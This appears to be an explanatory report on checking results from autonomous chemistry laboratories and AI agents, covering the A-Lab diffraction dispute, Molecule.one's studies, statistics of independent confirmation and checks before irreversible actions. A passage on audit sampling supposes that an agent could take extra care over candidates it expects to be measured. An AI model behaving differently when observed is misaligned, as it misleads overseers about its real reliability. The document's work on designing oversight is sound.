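### What a powder pattern can show

The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced planes. X-rays reflected from neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles, which follow from Bragg's law:

wavelength = 2 × d × sin θ

Here d is the distance between the planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so the instrument records a graph of intensity against the angle 2θ, with peaks at the angles that match the crystal's spacings. The peak positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and the peak heights depend on which atoms occupy it. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its compounds add together. *Rongzai agent* (2026) describes the method as compressing a three-dimensional structure into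 a one-dimensional profile, so some different structures give nearly the same graph.

Rietveld refinement fits a structural model to the whole pattern. The analyst proposes a structure for each compound in the sample, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. The software then adjusts the size of the repeating units, the amounts of the compounds, the widths of the peaks and the background until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining difference is

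R_wp = √[ Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)² ]

where the sums cover every point in the pattern and w gives noisier points less weight. Shin, Bridges and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them*, give 5% to 15% as typical for laboratory data.

R_wp is calculated over the whole pattern, so it can hide a small but decisive fault. Suppose a pattern contains 1,000,000 counts and a model fits it with an R_wp of 10%. A second model differs only in predicting an extra peak, 40 counts high across 20 points, where the measurement shows only a background of 100 counts. If w is 1 divided by the measured count, the first model has a weighted misfit of 10,000, and the false peak adds 20 × 40² / 100 = 320. R_wp rises only from 10.0% to 10.2%. The noise at each point is about 10 counts, so anyone who looks at the plot can see that the predicted peak is missing.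 For this reason, as Shin and colleagues explain, expert crystallographers inspect the plot before they accept a fit.

### The four kinds of error

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the 41 compounds that the A-Lab had made on its own and two that needed human help. In seven of these 43, the target made up less than half of the product. The paper counted errors in the other 36.

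| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

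Of the 36 compounds, 35 have at least one error, and some have several. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab made the one exception, CaFe₂P₂O₉, which other researchers had already reported. They think the laboratory made only three of its 58 targets as predicted and discovered nothing new, because all three were already known.

The most common error concerns disorder. Two elements of similar size and charge can share the same positions in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. Such a compound is called disordered, while one in which each element has its own positions is called ordered. Leeman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds for which the database had predicted an ordered version. They treat the two versions as different materials because the arrangement of the atoms can change properties such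 as magnetism and catalytic activity.

### One compound: Mg₃NiO₄

The Materials Project predicted that Mg₃NiO₄ would form a cubic crystal with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. The A-Lab did not make this crystal. The researchers then reground the product by hand, heated it to a higher temperature and reported success.

Chemists already knew a disordered alternative, in which magnesium and nickel share these positions at random. The two versions differ in the layers of atoms parallel to a face of the cube. In the predicted crystal, layers with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium alternate with layers that contain no nickel. X-rays scatter from electrons, and nickel has 28 while magnesium has 12, so the two kinds of layer reflect differently. The cube is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With copper X-rays, which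 have a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms, the alternation should produce a peak at

sin θ = 1.5406 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so 2θ = 21.1°

In the disordered crystal, every layer contains the same average mixture of magnesium and nickel, so reflections from successive layers cancel at 21.1° and the peak there disappears. The A-Lab's pattern has no peak at that angle. The structure file published with the paper also had the two metals mixed at random, although the paper claimed the ordered structure.

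The width of the cube shows that the composition was probably right. It is 4.2140 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content:

nickel share of the metal atoms = (4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 0.26

The formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires nickel to make up a fraction of 0.25 of the metal atoms. Leeman and colleagues therefore conclude that the sample had the intended composition but belonged to a family of magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. They accept that another recipe might produce the ordered version.

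The database favours ordered structures because of how researchers calculate its energies. The calculations put a whole atom at every position and assume a temperature of absolute zero. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) explains that they leave out configurational entropy, the advantage that a random arrangement gains as temperature rises. For a random mixture of three magnesium atoms to one nickel atom at 1,000 °C, or 1,273 K, the advantage is

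kT × (0.75 ln(1/0.75) + 0.25 ln(1/0.25)) = 62 meV per metal atom

where k is Boltzmann's constant and a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. Half of the atoms are oxygen, so this equals about 31 meV per atom. The ordered crystal stays more stable at that temperature only if ordering lowers its energy by more than this. For scale, the A-Lab accepted targets that were up to 10 meV per atom less stable than the best alternative.

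### Looking only for confirming evidence

A laboratory that checks only whether its target fits the diffraction pattern may miss that something else fits as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also try to explain the data with the starting powders and every known compound that could plausibly form from them.

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the fit in the A-Lab paper left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances: two of the starting powders and two barium compounds already in the ICSD. A pattern that known substances can explain is not evidence for a new compound.

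The A-Lab's analysis covered some alternative structures, because its neural network was trained on the diffraction patterns of known compounds containing the target's elements. This is a weaker test than fitting the alternative structures to the same data and comparing the fits. For MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, the critics found no sign that the researchers had considered the known disordered version.

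The critique has limits too. Leeman and colleagues had to trace the measurements from published plots, so their data were worse than the originals, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. For many compounds, they listed possible matches without fitting all of them. Their work shows that the evidence did not support the claims, but it cannot prove in every case that the target was absent.

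### The 2026 correction

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". They say they meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". According to the corrected paper, the targets were not in the algorithms' training data, but earlier experiments had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

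The researchers removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They then re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the re-analysis. It confirmed the A-Lab's conclusion for 36 compounds. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds.

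| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive from diffraction alone | 0 | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The corrected total is 38 of 57 when it includes the two compounds that needed human help, one of which was Mg₃NiO₄. The corrected paper and the critique both give a count of 36, but for different sets of compounds, because the critique included the human-assisted compounds and left out products containing less than half of the target. The PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still has a summary line that mentions 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, so readers should check which figure they are quoting.

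The correction settles only part of the dispute.

| Question | Szymanski and colleagues, after the correction | Leeman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Were the materials new to science? | They no longer claim so | No |
| Did the A-Lab make its targets? | Yes for 36; inconclusive for 4 | Only three, as predicted |
| Does a disordered version count? | Yes, if it keeps the target's composition and crystal structure | No, it is a different material and usually a known one |

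Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say the correction retracted the novelty claims, but the correction's own wording is weaker than that. They attribute the errors to treating an automated pipeline's output as a discovery without checking it independently.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as making the target. Szymanski and colleagues report that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the model includes the target. But they count a disordered version as the target, so this test cannot show that the product was the predicted ordered compound rather than a known disordered one. Both groups could accept the same fit for Mg₃NiO₄ and still disagree about whether the synthesis succeeded.

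Other disagreements are factual. When the critics attribute a diffraction pattern to a mixture of other compounds and the re-analysis finds the target compound, only one of them can be right. The re-analysis is reasonable evidence that the A-Lab often made something with the intended composition and basic structure, although it comes from the same researchers and uses the same measurements as the original paper. It is much weaker evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted.

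### Which checks passed and which failed

| Check | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robots carried out the recipes | Verification | Undisputed |
| The training data excluded the targets | Verification | Failed for one compound |
| The automated fits were good enough to interpret | Verification | Failed for 18 of 36 compounds, according to the critics |
| The product contained the target | Validation | Disputed |
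| The atoms were ordered as predicted | Validation | Contradicted for some compounds, not shown for others |
| The material was new to science | Literature search | Claim withdrawn |

The robots worked well. The exception rate averaged 3.9% across all stations over a year and a half, and staff could handle hardware exceptions without stopping the rest of the laboratory. Better robots would not have prevented the main problem, because even a flawless synthesis and a perfect measurement would not have revealed the disorder unless someone compared the ordered and disordered models.

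The novelty check failed because it only compared the targets with certain databases, and a known material can be missing from all of them. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD does not contain every published compound.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, when they tried to make 34 predicted compounds. They had screened out known compounds mainly with the databases, but a later literature search showed that three of the compounds they made had already been reported. One of these, YSnCu, was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical".

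### Measurements that could separate ordered from disordered structures

The right measurement depends on how ordering would change the pattern. Three of the A-Lab's targets show the range.

| Compound | Effect of ordering on the X-ray pattern | What the scan showed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | A new peak at 21.1° | No such peak | None needed for this sample |
| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | A new peak at 9.3° | Nothing, because the scan started at 10° | Scan again from a lower angle |
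| MgTi₂NiO₆ | Very small changes in peak heights | A pattern that the known disordered compound fits | Measure peak heights very precisely, or use neutrons |

Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so neutron diffraction can distinguish some elements that X-ray diffraction barely can, such as nickel, zinc and cobalt. Leeman and colleagues cite an earlier study of phosphates containing nickel mixed with zinc or cobalt, in which neutron diffraction showed that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of the two available positions.

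Single-crystal X-ray diffraction is another option. It records the direction of each reflection separately, whereas a powder pattern combines them. However, the laboratory first has to grow a suitable crystal.

Chemical analysis can show whether calcium entered a compound, but it cannot detect ordering, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same amounts. In a mixed powder, it may give only an average over all the compounds present.

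The analyst should fit both an ordered and a disordered model to any measurement. Di Gianluca and colleagues did this for their 34 compounds, made by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Eight formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. The researchers classed ten others as disordered versions, but the ordered model fitted three of these equally well. Two of the three contain iron and cobalt, which differ by only one electron. The peaks that would reveal their ordering are at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak.

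A model that estimates the chance of disorder from the composition alone could have predicted many of the failures. None of the 14 compounds with an estimated chance above 50% formed an ordered structure. All eight successes were among the 11 compounds with an estimated chance of disorder below 20% that passed two calculated tests of stability. These cut-offs still need to be tested on other compounds, because the researchers examined them on the same 34 results.

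Predictions of ordered compounds can succeed more often than this low rate suggests. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier search within one well-understood chemical family, in which 15 of 16 attempted compounds formed in the predicted ordered structure. Neither rate applies directly to the A-Lab, which made oxides and phosphates from powders.

### The similar dispute over MatterGen

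MatterGen, an AI model that proposes crystal structures, led to a similar argument. Its developers highlighted TaCr₂O₆, a compound that the model had proposed and a laboratory had made. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had made the disordered form in 1971. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report the critics' claim that the known material was also represented in the model's training data.

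*MatterGen* (2023) warned that the model might generate several ordered approximations of one disordered material. The developers also tried to match ordered structures with their disordered counterparts, as *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes, but the problem still arose. A search for earlier reports of a proposed crystal therefore has to cover known compounds in which some of the elements share positions, as well as exact copies.

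### What newer refinement agents can check

Shin and colleagues built an agent that runs Rietveld refinements and looks at the resulting plots. A scientist writes the rules for an acceptable analysis, and a second language model evaluates both the report and the steps that led to it. The researchers tested the agent mainly on one lithium-containing material, using scans lasting from about a minute to four hours.

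The agent produced a plausible fit to the four-hour scan, with an R_wp of 5.78%. The judging model failed the fit because the agent had let the software adjust more quantities than the rules allowed. Fits to this scan failed for the same reason in both development rounds that included it. This check verifies the procedure, and it would catch an agent that improves a fit by adding adjustable quantities that the data may not justify. The researchers have not shown that the agent can identify unknown compounds or analyse mixtures, both of which the A-Lab had to do.

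*Rongzai agent* describes another system, which fits neutron data as well as or better than human specialists, as measured by R_wp. This comparison cannot establish that the structures are correct, because an error may barely change R_wp, as with the false peak that raised it by only 0.2 percentage points.

A stronger test uses patterns from known structures. In *Verifiable pXRD*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) simulated patterns for 200 pure compounds and gave each agent the composition and the X-ray wavelength. A language model without tools recovered 27% of the structures. With crystallography software and guidance drawn from earlier attempts, it recovered 69%.

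These were clean patterns from single compounds, so the task was easier than analysing the A-Lab's mixed powders. Chen and colleagues also tested agents on 15 measured patterns from solid-state synthesis. Their improved agent fitted these patterns more closely on average and identified one compound that was missing from its reference library. But they caution that even a very close fit cannot rule out other structures that fit equally well.

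## Confirming a result with an independent measurement

X-ray diffraction could not settle some of the A-Lab's results because two structures fitted the same pattern. A second scan of the same powder would probably fit both structures again. To confirm a result, a laboratory needs a measurement that would come out differently if the result were wrong. The agent must not control this measurement, because an agent that prepares the sample or picks which readings to keep can repeat its mistake in the check.

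### What can differ between a result and its check

The table lists six things a laboratory can change, using the chemist's melting-point experiment as the example.

| What changes | Error it can remove | In the melting-point experiment | Error that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Contamination or damage in one batch | Melt a fresh, dried portion | The thermometer reads 3 °C too high |
| Instrument | A faulty sensor or a bad calibration | Use a second apparatus of the same type | Something other than melting absorbs heat |
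| Physical principle | A signal with more than one possible cause | Watch the solid turn to liquid under a microscope | An impurity lowers the melting point |
| Analysis software | A coding error or a skipped correction | Have a second program read the raw data | The raw data are wrong |
| Analyst | Choices that favour the expected answer | Ask someone who hasn't seen the agent's value | The sample or the instrument is at fault |
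| Laboratory | Local supplies, habits and conditions | Have another group make and melt the compound | Both groups follow the same faulty instructions |

A measurement based on a different physical principle can expose errors that a second instrument of the same type would repeat. Suppose solvent trapped in the crystals escapes at 110 °C, absorbing heat, and the analysis program reports this as melting. That second instrument would record the same signal, but a microscope would show that the powder was still solid.

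Two checks that seem independent can also share a source of error. Instruments from different makers may rely on the same reference sample for calibration, and two analysis programs may use the same database. Suppose an agent reports that a reaction needs no metal catalyst, but a trace of palladium in one ingredient is catalyzing it. A second laboratory that buys the ingredient from the same supplier may well get the same result. Measuring the ingredient's metal content would expose the error and would probably cost less than repeating the experiment. It therefore helps to list the ways a result could be wrong before choosing what to change in the second measurement.

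Changing everything at once gives the strongest confirmation if the results agree, but makes the cause hard to identify if they don't. If the agent reported 131 °C and another laboratory reports 134 °C for a new sample, either the powder or the apparatus could explain the difference. The chemist can then dry some of the original powder and melt it in the original apparatus. A result of 134 °C would suggest that moisture in the powder had lowered the agent's reading.

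### How much a second pass adds

As the test for unusual compounds showed, when only 10% of claims are true and a test passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, only about half of the claims that pass are true. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 such claims, then applies a second test, with the same error rates, to every claim that passes the first.

| Claims that pass | True | False | Share that are true |
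|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The first test and an independent second test | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| The first test and a second test that repeats 80% of its false passes | 81 | 73.8 | 52% |

In the last row, the second test repeats 72 of the 90 false passes. Its results on the other 18 are independent, and it passes 10% of them, which adds 1.8 false passes. The second pass raises the chance that a claim is true by only about two percentage points.

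The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9. An independent pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while the dependent pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.82, or about 1.1. If an independent measurement after the two dependent tests also passed, it would raise the chance that the claim is true from 52% to 91%.

Even if the second test repeats only 20% of the first one's false passes, the chance after two passes is 76% instead of 90%. A laboratory can estimate the overlap by running both tests on samples known not to contain the compound. If the first test wrongly passes 30 of them and the second passes 24 of the same 30, the second adds little evidence. If the second passes only three of the 30, the two tests behave as if they were independent.

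### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

Suppose a laboratory asks five agents whether two reagents can go in the same flask, and all five say yes. If the agents use the same language model, their agreement may mean only that the model never learned about a reaction between the two. Giving the agents different roles, such as "chemist" and "critic", changes their instructions but not the training they share.

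Repeating a run with the same model helps catch occasional mistakes, but not mistakes the model makes every time. For example, if an agent misreads a unit in one run out of ten, four more runs will probably reveal the mistake.

Agents from different suppliers may have the same weakness, because most deployed agents rely on a small set of proprietary models, as Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out. A reviewer should therefore check which model each agent used before counting their agreement as evidence. Using different models reduces this risk, but the laboratory would still learn more by mixing small amounts of the two reagents and analysing the product than from five agents' opinions. The agents are more useful for suggesting what might go wrong, so that the laboratory can test for it.

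### OpenAI and Molecule.one: robots first, then people

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one reported an improvement to Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to join a boronic acid to another molecule, often through a nitrogen atom. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, which are common in medicines, partly because the boronic acid breaks down before it can react. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, turned the proposal into laboratory instructions, ran the reactions in an automated laboratory and analysed the data.

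The preprint by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, describes two automated rounds of reactions. Each round tested 96 pairs of ingredients, under 53 sets of conditions in the first and 52 in the second, for a total of 10,080 reactions. TEMPO was the only one of ten oxidants to raise the average yield significantly. In the second round, the best conditions raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%.

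These yields are estimates. The instrument separates the mixture and measures how much light the product absorbs, and software converts this to a yield using a calculated absorption for each product. If the calculated value for one product were 20% too low, true yields of 20% without TEMPO and 32% with it would appear as 25% and 40%. TEMPO would still appear to raise the yield by the correct factor of 1.6, so the comparison is more reliable than either yield.

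Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand, in two groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4 | 10 |
| How the researchers chose them | High automated yields with TEMPO | A range of boronic acids, nine of them new to the study |
| Copper, relative to the sulfonamide | 10% with TEMPO, 40% without | 20% in both cases |
| Measurement | Same type as in the automated rounds, plus nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | Same type as in the automated rounds |
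| Pairs that improved with TEMPO | 3 | 8 |

The bench reactions were about 5 mL, nearly 190 times the volume of the automated ones, and three times as concentrated. They therefore tested whether the effect depended on tiny volumes or on the robots. For most pairs, however, the method of measuring the product stayed the same.

NMR is a more independent check for the first group. It detects atomic nuclei in a magnetic field, so it does not depend on how much light the product absorbs.

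| Pair | Change in product signal with TEMPO, original method | NMR yield without TEMPO | NMR yield with TEMPO | Change in NMR yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 3.7 | 10% | 33% | × 3.3 |
| 2 | × 3.2 | 27% | 59% | × 2.2 |
| 3 | × 0.8 | 49% | 42% | × 0.9 |
| 4 | × 3.0 | 36% | 99% | × 2.8 |

The two methods agree on whether each yield rose or fell, but NMR shows a smaller gain for all three pairs that improved. The results are therefore stronger evidence that TEMPO helps than of exactly how much it helps.

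If TEMPO had no effect and each pair were equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of at least 11 improvements in 14 would be 2.9%. But the researchers had chosen the first four pairs because those pairs did well with TEMPO. For the other ten, the chance of at least eight improvements is 5.5%. The evidence is stronger than this figure suggests, because the calculation doesn't include the size of the gains, and the product signal more than doubled for five of those ten.

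The second group also found that the effect may fail for electron-rich boronic acids. TEMPO helped with only one of the three they tested, but with all seven electron-poor ones.

An impurity could in principle have produced the gain. If it was in the TEMPO and the chemists used the same bottle as the robots, the bench repeats would have confirmed the wrong explanation. The yield generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, but adding more TEMPO would also have added more of the impurity. Better evidence against an impurity is that 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a related but separate chemical, worked about as well.

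All of these measurements came from the companies that made the claim. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, but their review produced no new data. OpenAI describes reproduction by independent laboratories as the stronger test still to come. Those laboratories will have the protocols and the bench results, but Molecule.one's chief executive told R&D World there was no plan to release the raw data from the automated reactions. Outsiders can therefore repeat the chemistry but cannot reanalyse most of the original evidence.

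### Google and Molecule.one: 384 experiments with one fault

Molecule.one's second project, with Google DeepMind, began on 2 October 2026 and combined Maria with the language model Gemini 4 Argon. The Chinese news site IT之家 and UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* base their summaries of the preprint on a TechCrunch report. People asked the system to find valuable new reagents and design a single-container procedure. Within three days, it had proposed removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks through a carbon–carbon bond.

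Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it. The reactions produced some promising intermediate compounds, but almost none lost the nitrogen atom as intended. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the AI system had noticed this beforehand.

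The 384 experiments could not make up for this mistake because nearly all of them shared it. Suppose Maria had used the two ingredients together in only half of them, and the reaction worked 40% of the time without that combination. The other 192 experiments would have produced about 77 successes, and the contrast would have pointed to the faulty combination. In the actual round, one experiment without the combination succeeded, which was a useful clue, but one success could have had another cause.

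The chemists ran some confirming experiments themselves and then asked the system to plan another automated round. The new round replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. Because these changes were made together, the success rate does not show how much of the improvement came from replacing the ingredient. The chemists' examination of the failed products is better evidence about the cause.

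In the final round, six of seven single-container reactions gave the intended product. Even if these seven are typical of the reactions later users will try, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from 42% to nearly 100%.

| Check | Who made it | What it could reveal | What it shared with the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination of the failed products | Chemists | A cause that the AI system had missed | The reactions under examination |
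| Confirming experiments between rounds | Chemists | A fault in the automated procedure | The project team and its explanation |
| 37 successes in 96 | The automated laboratory | Whether the revised conditions worked | Maria and the robots |
| 6 successes in 7 | The automated laboratory | Whether the single-container version worked | Maria and the robots |

Neither account mentions a repeat by an outside laboratory. The chemists found that the AI system had misread papers it cited, so its description of earlier work needed checking too.

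Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds, and that 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. But a catalogue search cannot show whether the reaction is new. Holovach, Melnykov and colleagues (2023) had already joined aldehydes and amines, two common types of building block, and then removed the nitrogen to leave a carbon–carbon bond. They estimated that their approach could produce almost 600,000 compounds, few of which appeared in existing databases. This kind of chemistry can therefore be expected to produce new compounds even if the reaction is not new. The 2026 work may still be new in a narrower sense, either in its reagent or in combining the steps in a single container.

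### Has an agent made a discovery from end to end?

In a July 2026 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified a case of an AI agent "experimentally self-validating a genuinely novel discovery" that it had made on its own from start to finish. The two Molecule.one studies are good tests of this claim because their AI systems proposed the ideas and robots did most of the experiments. The first study appeared a month before the roadmap, and the second project started three months after it.

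| Part of the statement | OpenAI and Molecule.one | Google and Molecule.one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the idea | It proposed the idea; people selected it | It proposed the idea within a brief from people |
| The agent directed the experiments alone | No; people corrected the plan and helped prepare materials | No; people corrected the plan and found the incompatible ingredients |
| The agent validated the result | Partly; people did the bench repeats | Partly; people did some of the confirming experiments |
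| The discovery was new | TEMPO was known in this reaction; its benefit for primary sulfonamides appears to be new | The sequence of steps was known; the single-container version may be new |

Neither case contradicts the statement. People also shaped the first project before any reaction took place. According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, chemists considered a shortlist at the end of each phase and passed a few proposals on with suggestions. They later removed one solvent from the plan because it might have reacted with the stronger oxidants.

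The companies themselves use cautious wording. OpenAI calls its workflow "near-autonomous, not fully autonomous", and Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* also uses "near-autonomous". Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, goes slightly further in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, where he writes that the system in the first project worked "largely autonomously". That is a fair description of the automated rounds, but less so of the selection of ideas and the bench repeats.

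A later candidate comes from *Sage-Taiyi* (2026), which describes an AI system that designed a light-driven reaction between alkenes and aromatic amines. The study reports 61 evaluations over five rounds and says that nobody had reported this type of coupling before. It would be a counterexample only if, besides improving yields, the system had validated the reaction itself and someone else verified the result and its novelty.

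The roadmap's statement combines two questions that a reviewer should keep apart, whether the workflow is autonomous and whether its result has been independently confirmed. Being "self-validating" is a requirement for autonomy, but an independent measurement is by definition outside the agent's control. An agent that did everything itself could therefore meet this requirement and still need outside confirmation. For someone deciding whether to use TEMPO, the bench repeats by people make the result more trustworthy, although they make the workflow less autonomous.

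### Which candidates to measure

Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that the discovery of useful molecules is not limited by a lack of ideas. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a 2026 position paper, adds that agents widen the gap between the number of results and the number people can check. This gap can be large. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* advertises a capacity of 12,000 small-scale experiments a week, while the chemists in the TEMPO study repeated 14 pairs by hand.

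A laboratory that cannot check every result should consider both how doubtful each one is and how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong. Suppose it has three claims, and testing each one takes a five-day measurement that reliably shows whether the claim is wrong.

| Claim | Chance that it is wrong | Days lost if the laboratory relies on it and it is wrong | Expected loss without a measurement |
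|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 200 | 10 days |
| B | 40% | 10 | 4 days |
| C | 20% | 100 | 20 days |

The laboratory should measure C first and then A. Claim B is the most doubtful, but measuring it costs more than the expected loss. This calculation is only as accurate as the estimated chances of error, and an agent's own confidence may be a poor guide to them.

The laboratory should reserve some measurements for candidates drawn at random from everything the agent accepted. If it measures only the candidates with the highest predicted performance, it learns how often those succeed, which may differ from the success rate of the rest. The draw should come after the agent has submitted its list, and the agent should have no part in it. Otherwise, the agent could take more care over the candidates it expects the laboratory to measure.

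A laboratory can estimate how many good candidates the agent missed by measuring a random sample of the ones it rejected. Suppose an agent accepts 200 materials out of 10,000. The laboratory measures 40 randomly chosen accepted materials and finds that 30 are good. It also measures 60 randomly chosen rejected materials and finds that three are good.

estimated good materials accepted = 200 × 30/40 = 150

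estimated good materials rejected = 9,800 × 3/60 = 490

The agent seems to have missed more than three times as many good materials as it found, even though only 5% of the rejected sample were good. The estimate of missed materials is rough because it is based on three successes, and its 95% confidence interval is about 100 to 1,360. It still gives the laboratory a reason to examine the selection rule.

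The 14 bench pairs in the TEMPO study were not a random sample, so 11 out of 14, or 79%, is not an estimate of the share of all possible pairs that would benefit. The researchers chose four pairs with high automated yields, which made sense for testing whether the best results would hold at a larger scale. They chose ten boronic acids for variety, which was a better way to look for limits.

### What a sample without failures shows

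The airbag calculation also applies to a sample of an agent's results. If the laboratory draws 59 at random from a very large set, measures each one independently and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. It cannot say that the rate is zero. More generally, after n passes and no failures, the upper limit is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

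Seven clean passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%, and 14 with a rate as high as 19%. A short list needs a slightly smaller sample. For 200 results, 51 clean passes are enough to support a failure rate below 5%.

If one result fails, the laboratory has to report it. It cannot repair the result and count it as a pass. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 measurements to support the same 5% limit, and the laboratory should choose that plan in advance. If the laboratory changes the workflow to remove the cause of the failure, it needs a new sample, because the first one came from the old workflow.

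The limit also depends on how well the measurement detects failures. Suppose the measurement shares most of the workflow's errors and detects only 20% of wrong results. Fifty-nine clean passes then show that the rate of detectable failures is below 5%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 25% (5%/0.20). If the measurement detected 90% of wrong results, the limit would be about 5.6%.

Finally, the results must be able to fail independently of one another. If a robot fills a plate of 96 wells from one contaminated bottle, every well may be wrong, while the next plate is fine. Fifty-nine results from a single good plate would all pass, but they would provide little evidence about how often a whole plate fails. The laboratory should spread the sample over many plates, days and batches of ingredients, and count plates instead of wells if a fault usually affects the whole plate.

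## Checking high-consequence actions against measurements the agent does not control

If an action could burst a reactor or use up the last of a rare material, the laboratory needs to check it before the agent takes it, because the damage cannot be undone. By contrast, the laboratory can still withdraw a wrong result that it finds later in a random sample.

Suppose an agent is about to heat a dilute solution in a sealed 100 mL steel reactor from 25 °C to 150 °C. According to its records, a pump delivered 50 mL. The solution expands by about 9% on heating, as water does, so the agent expects 54 mL of liquid and a pressure of about 6 bar, well below the reactor's limit of 20 bar. The reasoning is correct, but the records omit 45 mL left in the reactor by an earlier run that stopped halfway. The reactor therefore holds 95 mL, which would expand to 103 mL. The liquid will fill the vessel before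 it reaches 150 °C, and because liquids barely compress, the pressure will then rise steeply.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want independent measurements for high-consequence actions because "an agent can reason soundly from a mistaken picture of the world". If a reactor holds 45 g more than the agent's records show, a reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning will find no mistake in it, and neither will a second language model that reads the same records. A scale under the reactor would reveal the extra mass in seconds.

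The wrong volume would also affect the pressure estimate, the heating plan and, if the reactor did not fail, the calculated yield. Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues (2025) point out in *ControlA* that an agent's false outputs can pass undetected through a workflow and corrupt later steps.

### Which actions need the check

Checking every action this way would be slow. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and that a laboratory should increase that autonomy only as auditable evidence of reliability accumulates. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly distinguishes false statements, which it calls undesirable, from wrong commands to a laboratory, which can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

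| Action | Cost of a mistake | Danger | Reversible? | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun an analysis | Minutes of computing | None | Yes | The usual software checks |
| Put 1 mL of water in an empty vial | One vial | None | Yes | None; weigh the vial afterwards |
| Dissolve the last 20 mg of a compound | Three months of synthesis | Low | No | Confirm the solvent with a separate measurement |
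| Heat a sealed reactor | The reactor and nearby equipment | Burst vessel, burns | No | Separate sensors and an automatic cut-off |

The worst entry in an action's row should determine its grade. Dissolving the last of a compound is hardly dangerous, but a mistake would delay the work by three months, and averaging the columns would make the action look minor.

The grade also depends on the circumstances. Heating an open dish of water to 60 °C is routine, but the same command sent to a sealed vessel of solvent may not be. The laboratory should grade the running total as well as each step, because adding 1 mL to a 50 mL flask is harmless but sixty such additions would overflow it.

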